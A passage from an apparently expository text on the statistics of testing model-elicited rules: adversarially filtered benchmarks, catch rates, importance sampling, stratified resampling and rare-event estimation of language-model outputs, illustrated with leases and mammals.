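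Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that such sets guarantee low scores for current models without measuring the abilities that people care about. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this concern with 18 models. They repeatedly removed the examples that simple classifiers could easily label using one model's internal representations. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

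The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model, and a model usually dropped several places when the filter was based on it. *Adversarial NLI* has the same problem. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on the examples from the second and third rounds, in which the writers were trying to make it answer incorrectly. Random guessing would have scored higher, so this result reflects how the examples were selected as well as what the model can do.

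The targeted model does so badly because the counterexamples were selected for its failures. Suppose models A and B each break a rule on 100 of 10,000 objects, a violation rate of 1%, and 30 of these objects are the same. On the 100 counterexamples found against A, A fails every time and B fails 30% of the time. The results are reversed on the 100 found against B. This selection effect is also why the sentence pairs that Minervini and Riedel selected with one network were so much harder for that network than for another.

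Phang and colleagues do not reject adversarial sets. The filtered examples were harder for nearly all the models, and rankings inevitably become noisy when all the models score close to chance. They advise testing many models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model that helped to make it, which seems right. A counterexample that a person has checked is evidence of a real failure however it was found, but a score on a collection of counterexamples can't show how often a model fails or which of two models fails more.

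The collection may also contain many bad labels. Suppose 2% of the answers in an answer key are wrong, and a model gets 90% of the other questions right. Wrong answers in the key then cause about 17% of the model's apparent failures, so a test made only of those failures has a wrong answer in the key for about 17% of its questions. In Phang and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed less with each other on examples that survived filtering by stronger models. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 models got wrong, most of which asked for the "most appropriate" answer instead of one that is objectively correct.

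Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, is a prominent example because its compilers rejected questions that leading models could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from it had a wrong or physically meaningless reference answer. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers, which raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the corrected items. A good remedy is to sort the failures by cause before counting them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts decide whether the model, the grader or the test was at fault, and counted only the model's errors.

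### What an unsuccessful search shows

An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that an implication holds when the search has a higher *catch rate*, the probability of finding a counterexample if the implication is false.

Suppose 30% of the implications on a list are false and the search catches 70% of the false ones. Of 1,000 implications, 300 are false, and the search catches 210 of them. The survivors are the 90 that it missed and the 700 true ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a survivor is false is

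(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 11%.

So the search has reduced the probability from 30% to 11%. The answer depends heavily on both inputs:

| Catch rate | If 10% of the list is false | If 30% is false | If 60% is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 23% | 51% |
| 70% | 3% | 11% | 31% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2% | 7% |

Most of the implications that Yang and Lee could score in their ten-symptom runs were false, even though all of them had survived a search for counterexamples.

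A targeted search can find fewer violations than random play. Balogh and Jelasity played against the model trained on human games, starting from random openings. The opponent that tried to distort the readout of the board got the model to make an illegal move in only 8.0% of games, compared with 24.4% for random moves and 66.7% for the strongest opponent. Testing with only the first opponent would have made the model look much sounder than it is.

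Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting false implications:

1. Write implications that resemble those on the list and have known exceptions. One way is to delete a condition from a true rule, as *Learning to Disprove* does with theorems.
2. Mix them into the list without marking them.
3. Run the same search on the whole list, with the same budget for each implication.
4. Calculate the share of the planted implications that the search refutes.

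Estimating the search's catch rate precisely takes a fair number of implications known to be false. If the search catches 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 88%. In the example above, the probability that a surviving implication is false could then be anywhere from 5% to 19%. If the search catches 70 of 100, that range narrows to between 8% and 15%.

The planted implications also have to be as hard to refute as the real ones. A random sample of 200 relevant objects almost always includes a counterexample to a rule that fails 5% of the time. It includes one to the rule about leases 84% of the time, and to "mammal → bears live young" only 14% of the time. Someone who planted only rules with common exceptions would greatly overestimate the share of false rules that the search refutes. The false rules that survive tend to have the rarest exceptions, or exceptions where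 the search didn't look.

Planting true implications is also useful, because the calculation assumes that the search never rejects one. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the true rules, the probability that a survivor is false rises only from 11% to 12.5%, but a quarter of the rejected rules are true. *Penumbra* (2026), which searches for responses that violate regulations, ran this kind of check on its evaluators with 99 responses that complied with the rules, a third of which came as close as possible to breaking them. For mammals, a good rule to plant would be "every mammal produces milk", which is true but looks false because of the platypus.

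Nobody seems to have published a catch rate for implications elicited from a language model. Williams and colleagues did something similar with a single known failure. They found that an automated review of their simulated conversations would have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

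## Can a targeted search give an unbiased violation rate?

A targeted search can give an unbiased violation rate if we know how likely it was to draw each object. In the lease example, the search drew too many unusual leases, but if we know how much more likely it was to draw them, we can give each one correspondingly less weight.

### Weighting the draws

Let p(x) be the frequency of object x among the objects that satisfy the premise, under the reference distribution. Let q(x) be the probability that a draw by the search produces x. This q is the *proposal distribution*. Finally, let f(x) be 1 if x fails the conclusion and 0 if it doesn't. The violation rate is then

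v = Σ p(x) f(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

v = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. So we can draw n objects from q, give each the weight p/q, and calculate

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] f(xᵢ).

Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

In the lease example, the rule fails for 0.1% of the ordinary leases, which make up 98% of the population, and for 40% of the unusual ones (homes tied to a job), which make up 2%. The second researcher took 80% of the draws from the unusual group. The weights are therefore 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 for an unusual lease and 0.98/0.2 = 4.9 for an ordinary one. On average, the estimate is

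0.8 × 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.001 × 4.9 = 0.00898,

which is the true rate of 0.9%.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single run can be well off. Of this researcher's 200 leases, only 40 are ordinary. In about 96% of runs, none of those 40 breaks the rule and the estimate is close to 0.8%. In most of the other runs, one does, which adds 4.9/200, or 2.45 percentage points, and raises the estimate to about 3.2%.

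The weights also don't correct wrong labels. A single ordinary lease that the model wrongly labels as a violation would raise the estimate by the same 2.45 points. The counterexamples with the largest weights are worth checking first, since there are few of them and they can change the result the most.

### Why the most productive search isn't the best estimator

How much the estimate varies between runs depends on how the search divides its draws. The variance per draw is

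Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − v².

Dividing it by the number of draws and taking the square root gives the standard error. For the leases, this works out as follows:

| Share of draws from the unusual group | Hit rate | Variance per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random sample) | 0.9% | 0.0089 |
| 29% | 12% | 0.0018 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.0022 |
| 80% | 32% | 0.0049 |
| 95% | 38% | 0.0193 |

Splitting 200 draws evenly between the two groups gives an estimate as precise as one from about 820 random draws. Taking 80% of the draws from the unusual group finds over 50% more counterexamples than an even split, but the estimate is only as precise as one from about 360 random draws. At 95%, the estimate is less precise than one from a random sample of the same size. Precision is highest when 29% of the draws come from the unusual group, although someone who only wanted counterexamples would take every draw from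 that group.

A formula from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explains the pattern. With h for the hit rate, they split the variance per draw into two parts:

v² × [(1 − h)/h + D/h].

The first part of the variance shrinks as the hit rate rises. In the second part, D measures how much the search's mix of counterexamples differs from the population's. D is zero if the search makes every counterexample more likely by the same factor. Unusual leases account for 89% of violations in the population, but 99.9% of those found by the search with an 80% share. For that search, the first part of the variance is 0.0002 and the second is about 0.0048.

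In theory, the estimate's variance can fall to zero. If a search drew only counterexamples, each in proportion to its frequency in the population, every draw would have a weight equal to the violation rate, so one draw would give the exact rate. But calculating that weight requires already knowing the violation rate.

### Violations that the search can't reach

The derivation divides by q(x), so it works only if q is positive for every object that breaks the rule and occurs in the population. q can be zero for objects that obey the rule, because they add nothing to the sum.

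Suppose the researcher draws all 200 leases from the unusual group. The weighted estimate is then 0.8% on average, because it leaves out the ordinary leases that break the rule. The error is small here, but if the rule failed for 1% of ordinary leases, the true rate would be 1.8% and the estimate would still be 0.8%. The variance per draw is only 0.0001, lower than for any search in the table, so the estimate looks very precise. The researcher couldn't detect the error from the data, because the search never draws the leases that contain the missing violations.

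Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured an underestimate of this kind. They estimated how often a small model that writes children's stories would continue a given opening with text that scored above a toxicity threshold. Two existing methods sampled from distributions that favoured such texts, and both gave estimates within 8% of the reference value. The researchers then reused the same samples with lower thresholds, so that milder texts also counted. At the lowest threshold, both estimates were about 60% too low, because the methods had rarely sampled the milder texts. Someone who searched for violations of one rule and reused the samples for a broader rule could underestimate the broader rule's violation rate in the same way.

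A very small q causes nearly the same problem as a q of zero. If 99% of the draws come from the unusual group, each ordinary lease has a weight of 98. The method is then unbiased, but a sample of 200 draws includes an ordinary violation only about 0.2% of the time. Nearly every run therefore gives an estimate of about 0.8%, and in the rare run that includes an ordinary violation, that violation raises the estimate by 49 percentage points. The weights in a single sample don't reveal this danger. In a small constructed example by Yang and colleagues, most samples missed the neglected region, and the unevenness calculated from them was far too low.

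A good precaution is to take some of the draws from the reference distribution itself. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. If a fifth of the draws come at random from the whole population, q is at least a fifth of p everywhere, so no weight can exceed 5. But if the targeted draws miss some kind of lease, only the random draws can include it, so a sample of 200 covers that kind no better than 40 random draws would.

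### When the premise rate is also unknown

So far, every draw has satisfied the premise. Often we learn whether an object does only after drawing and labelling it, so we have to estimate how common such objects are as well. Let p now be the frequency of an object in the whole population, and let a(x) be 1 if x satisfies the premise and 0 otherwise. With w for the weight p/q, the estimate becomes

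Σ wᵢ a(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ a(xᵢ).

Suppose a register lists 190,000 ordinary leases and 10,000 for homes tied to a job, but doesn't show who pays on time. A researcher draws 5,000 from each group, so the weights are 1.9 and 0.1. Among the ordinary leases, 2,579 turn out to satisfy the premise and 3 of those break the rule. Among the others, 1,000 satisfy the premise and 400 break the rule. The estimate is

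(3 × 1.9 + 400 × 0.1) / (2,579 × 1.9 + 1,000 × 0.1) = 45.7 / 5,000 ≈ 0.9%.

Dividing by the 10,000 draws instead would give 0.46%, which is the share of *all* leases that are counterexamples.

This estimate is biased, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. But the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias rarely matters unless very few draws satisfy the premise. Using a ratio also means the weights need to be right only up to a constant factor, which cancels.

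The condition on q is now stricter. The search must also be able to reach objects that satisfy the premise and obey the rule, because they contribute to the denominator. A researcher who drew only homes tied to a job would get 400/1,000, or 40%. Leaving out the ordinary leases greatly raises the estimate here, whereas it lowered the estimate when we knew how common the premise was.

### Why a language model's proposals have no known weights

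Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any search for failures can double as an estimator, as long as one can compute p/q. For a search that draws from groups of known size, that is easy. For a language model that answers "Which tenants might have to leave early?", it is usually impossible, for several reasons:

- The same object has many names and descriptions. The probability of proposing the platypus is the sum of the probabilities of every possible answer that mentions it, under any name and in any position.
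- Commercial services generally don't reveal the probabilities of the words that their models produce, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, note.
- Later steps change the probabilities. People merge duplicates, ask for "something different" and pursue the leads that look promising.
- We often don't know p either. A model may describe a tenant who lives above the shop where she works and whose employer has just sold the building, but nobody knows what share of real leases fit that description.

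One could estimate q by repeating the request many times. But if a model proposes a certain lease in 3 of 1,000 conversations, a 95% interval for the lease's q runs from 0.06% to 0.9%, so the weight is uncertain by a factor of about 14. There is also no way to weight objects that the model never proposes.

When there is a list of real objects, such as leases, the model doesn't need to propose any. It could instead score each lease for how likely it is to break the rule. A random number generator could then pick leases with probabilities that depend on the scores, so both p and q would be known exactly.

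This works less well in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to estimate how often a model gets exam questions wrong from a small number of graded answers. They set each question's probability of selection by how uncertain a weaker model was about it. On all four of their test sets, this did no better than picking questions at random. They attribute this to questions that the weaker model found easy and the stronger one didn't, which had a low probability of selection and therefore a very large weight. Similarly, if a search draws a lease at a fiftieth of its normal rate and that lease breaks the rule, it counts as 50 violations. In a sample of 200, it would add 25 percentage points to the estimate.

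### Sampling again inside and outside a subgroup

The more reliable approach is to use the search only to learn where the rule fails, and then to estimate the rate from new random samples:

1. Search by any method, and read the counterexamples to see what they have in common.
2. Describe a subgroup that contains many of them, such as "homes that come with a job". It must be possible to tell whether an object belongs without knowing whether it breaks the rule.
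3. Find out what share of the relevant population belongs to the subgroup.
4. Draw new objects at random, some from inside the subgroup and some from outside, and label them.
5. Multiply the violation rate in each part by that part's share of the population, and add the results.

If the subgroup's share is W, and k₁ of n₁ objects inside it and k₂ of n₂ outside it break the rule, the estimate is

W × k₁/n₁ + (1 − W) × k₂/n₂.

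The search's q is unknown, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because the search only defines the subgroup. For the same reason, the leases the search found can't be part of the new samples unless a random draw picks them again.

Suppose the new samples contain 100 leases from inside the subgroup and 100 from outside it, and that 39 of those inside and none of those outside break the rule. The estimated overall rate is 0.02 × 39% = 0.78%. Most of the uncertainty comes from outside the subgroup, where finding no violations in 100 leases is still compatible with a rate of 3.0%, which would make the overall rate about 3.7%. A targeted search can make us very sure about the subgroup, but we need random samples from outside it to limit how many violations the search could have missed.

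The estimate stays unbiased even if the subgroup is poorly chosen. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that an estimate of this type is unbiased for any division into groups, as long as each group gets at least one random draw. If the homes tied to a job broke the rule no more often than others, the researcher would lose only some precision.

The subgroup's share is a more likely source of error. If homes tied to a job make up 3% of the leases instead of 2%, the estimate should average 1.3% instead of 0.9%. When no register gives the share, researchers can estimate it by drawing a larger random sample and checking only whether each lease belongs to the subgroup. This is usually much easier than finding out whether the rule holds for that lease.

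How should one divide the new draws? *Neyman allocation*, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, gives the lowest variance. *TS-Neyman* (2026) states it in terms of a group's size N and the standard deviation S of the results within it: the number of draws from each group should be proportional to

N × S, where S ≈ √(rate × (1 − rate)) for a yes-or-no result.

For the leases, this puts 48 of 200 draws inside the subgroup and 152 outside. The standard error is then 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for a plain random sample of 200.

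The formula requires the rates we are trying to estimate, so people usually start with a small pilot sample. When violations are rare, the pilot may miss them entirely. A pilot of 50 ordinary leases has a 95% chance of containing no violation. The estimated S for ordinary leases is then zero, and the formula assigns no further draws to them, though they make up 98% of the population. Liu, Liu and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.75 to each group's S. Since S can't exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no result, no group's sampling rate can then be more than 1.67 times another's. They divided exam questions into five groups by the weaker model's uncertainty, and with 70 graded answers the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random selection. The gain can be much larger when violations are rare and the search has found a subgroup that contains most of them.

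Neyman allocation, which minimizes variance, isn't always best for making a decision. According to *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026), when people decide about a model update as the labels come in, it can undersample some of the prompts where a bad result would matter most.

For "mammal → bears live young", the subgroup is the monotremes. There are only five species, so we can label them all, and they contribute exactly 5/6,791, or 0.07%, to the violation rate. If a random sample of 300 other mammals contains no egg-layer, the 95% upper bound for the rest is 1.0%. The overall violation rate is therefore at least 0.07% and probably at most 1.1%. The random sample alone would have given about the same upper bound, but a lower bound of zero.

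### Estimates for random inputs

Researchers have used importance sampling and related methods to estimate how often language models do rare things, though apparently not yet to test elicited implications. Some of these studies draw inputs at random and use a deterministic model. Others keep the prompt fixed and sample the model's answers. The first design is closer to measuring a violation rate, because objects drawn from a population are random inputs.

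Wu and Hilton's 2024 study is the main early example with random inputs. They used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code. For each kind, they picked up to 256 words or word fragments that the model rarely predicts as the next one, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random texts. The methods under test could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

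Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One raised the probability of words that push the model towards the target, treating each position in the text separately. The other changed one word at a time and tended to keep changes that made the target more likely. Two further methods fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or outputs in ordinary cases and extrapolated to the rare ones, without searching for examples.

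Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. For the four-layer model, the average scores were 1.48 and 1.92 for the two kinds of importance sampling and 2.16 and 2.48 for extrapolation. Giving the same best-fitting constant every time scored 2.62. All the methods were an improvement on random sampling, but none was accurate.

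They are still interested in extrapolation because finding an example can be much harder than estimating how common examples are. If a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that leads to a given output, yet the probability of that output would be easy to calculate. Similarly, exceptions to an elicited implication could be common enough to matter even if no search can find them.

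To apply the method to implications, we would replace "the model predicts the target word" with "the model labels the object as satisfying the premise and failing the conclusion". The method suits yes-or-no labels because each is a single word. In Wu and Hilton's texts, each word is independent of the others, so p is a simple product. A template with slots has a similar structure, but p is harder to work out because the slots of real objects are seldom independent. For example, homes that come with a job are probably more common in the countryside, so p would have to include how often each combination occurs. The search also uses the model's internal gradients, which are available only for open models, so a search on a closed model would need a different score to guide it.

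Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and random inputs in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest events, the importance sampling methods often found no examples and estimated a probability of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real application.

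Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When both errors counted about equally, their new method, which searches the model's internal states instead of texts, scored best on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an extrapolation method that tends to guess too high did better.

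The same choice arises when estimating violation rates. Someone who uses a rule to advise tenants will probably prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low, while someone deciding which of a thousand rules to discard may care about both errors equally. Searching among internal states would be harder to apply here because, as Parulekar and Liu acknowledge, some of the states may not correspond to any text. In a search for exceptions, such a state would count as a violation even though there would be no object that breaks the rule.

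Even the "true" values in these tests are uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

### Estimates for a fixed prompt

The other studies estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to one prompt. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) gave a small story-writing model the opening "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc" and asked how often the continuation would be very hard to read. Their method cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours hard-to-read texts. They repeat this with rules that favour such texts more or less strongly, which produces several overlapping samples. They then weight the texts to recover how often the original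 model would write them, and estimate the unknown constants in the weights from the same data.

This method generated about as many words as 4.2 million ordinary stories, but reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could. The estimates of the smallest probabilities are rough, because some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs. Many of the texts that scored as most difficult were also just repetitive. In one, a character's name ended in "rurururu" repeated for dozens of syllables, which a readability formula based on word length rates as extremely advanced. A search for counterexamples that follows a score can likewise find texts that score highly but aren't real counterexamples.

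Angell et al. and Yang et al. both estimate how often a model gives an undesirable answer by sampling from an altered version that gives such answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For harmful answers, Angell et al. matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang et al. tested their method on more than 300 harmless rare events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. With a small model and 128 samples per estimate, it could still be off by a factor of about 16 in the worst 5% of runs.

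*Weighted ensemble sampling* doesn't need p/q at all. It samples only from the original distribution, but in stages, and copies the partial results that look promising. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 for simulations of how proteins bind to each other, and Liu, Didier and colleagues adapted it to language models. The method is easiest to explain with leases:

1. Start 100 descriptions by drawing only the type of home, at its real frequency. Each description has a weight of 1/100.
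2. Group the descriptions. Typically, about 2 are homes tied to a job and 98 are not.
3. Copy or drop descriptions at random until each group has 50, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members. The homes tied to a job now weigh 0.02/50 each, and the others 0.98/50.
4. Draw the next detail for each description, again at its real frequency, and regroup if necessary.
5. When the descriptions are complete, label them and add up the weights of those that break the rule.

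Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the result is unbiased however one forms the groups. In their study, the partial results are unfinished answers to a fixed prompt, and each stage adds more words. To apply the method to objects, we would need to know how often each detail occurs given the earlier ones, which is difficult. We would also need enough descriptions at the start. There is a 13% chance that none of the first 100 describes a home tied to a job, which would leave no such description to copy.

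Their results for one story opening again show that a high hit rate doesn't make a good estimate. The event had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples, and the researchers repeated it 40 times for each way of forming groups:

| How the unfinished stories were grouped | Hit rate | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| By their toxicity score so far | 97% | 0.38 |
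| By the model's internal state, then by toxicity score (three versions) | 54% to 77% | 1.0 to 2.2 |

The version with the highest hit rate was less efficient than plain sampling. Its average estimate was also 50% off, compared with 1% to 4% for the others, but those percentages are weak evidence. The estimates varied so much between runs that even an average over 40 runs has a standard error of 25% or more, and the reference value is based on only 13 hits. The differences in efficiency are better evidence because they come from the spread between runs. The best version only doubled the efficiency of plain sampling.

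A fixed-prompt method doesn't give a violation rate by itself, because it covers only one object or request. If the prompt asks whether the platypus bears live young, the method measures how often the model's answer differs from its usual one, which is a kind of label error.

Fixed-prompt methods are more useful for rules about a model's own conduct, such as "the model refuses every request of this kind". Each request x then has its own probability r(x) of getting an answer that breaks the rule, and the violation rate is

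Σ p(x) r(x).

One could draw requests at random and estimate r for each with one of these methods. This would take many requests, since Angell and colleagues found that even an innocuous rewording can change r by several orders of magnitude. If most violations come from a few unusual requests, a random sample may miss those requests, however precisely one measures r for the others. One would then need a targeted search over requests, followed by new samples from inside and outside the subgroup it finds.
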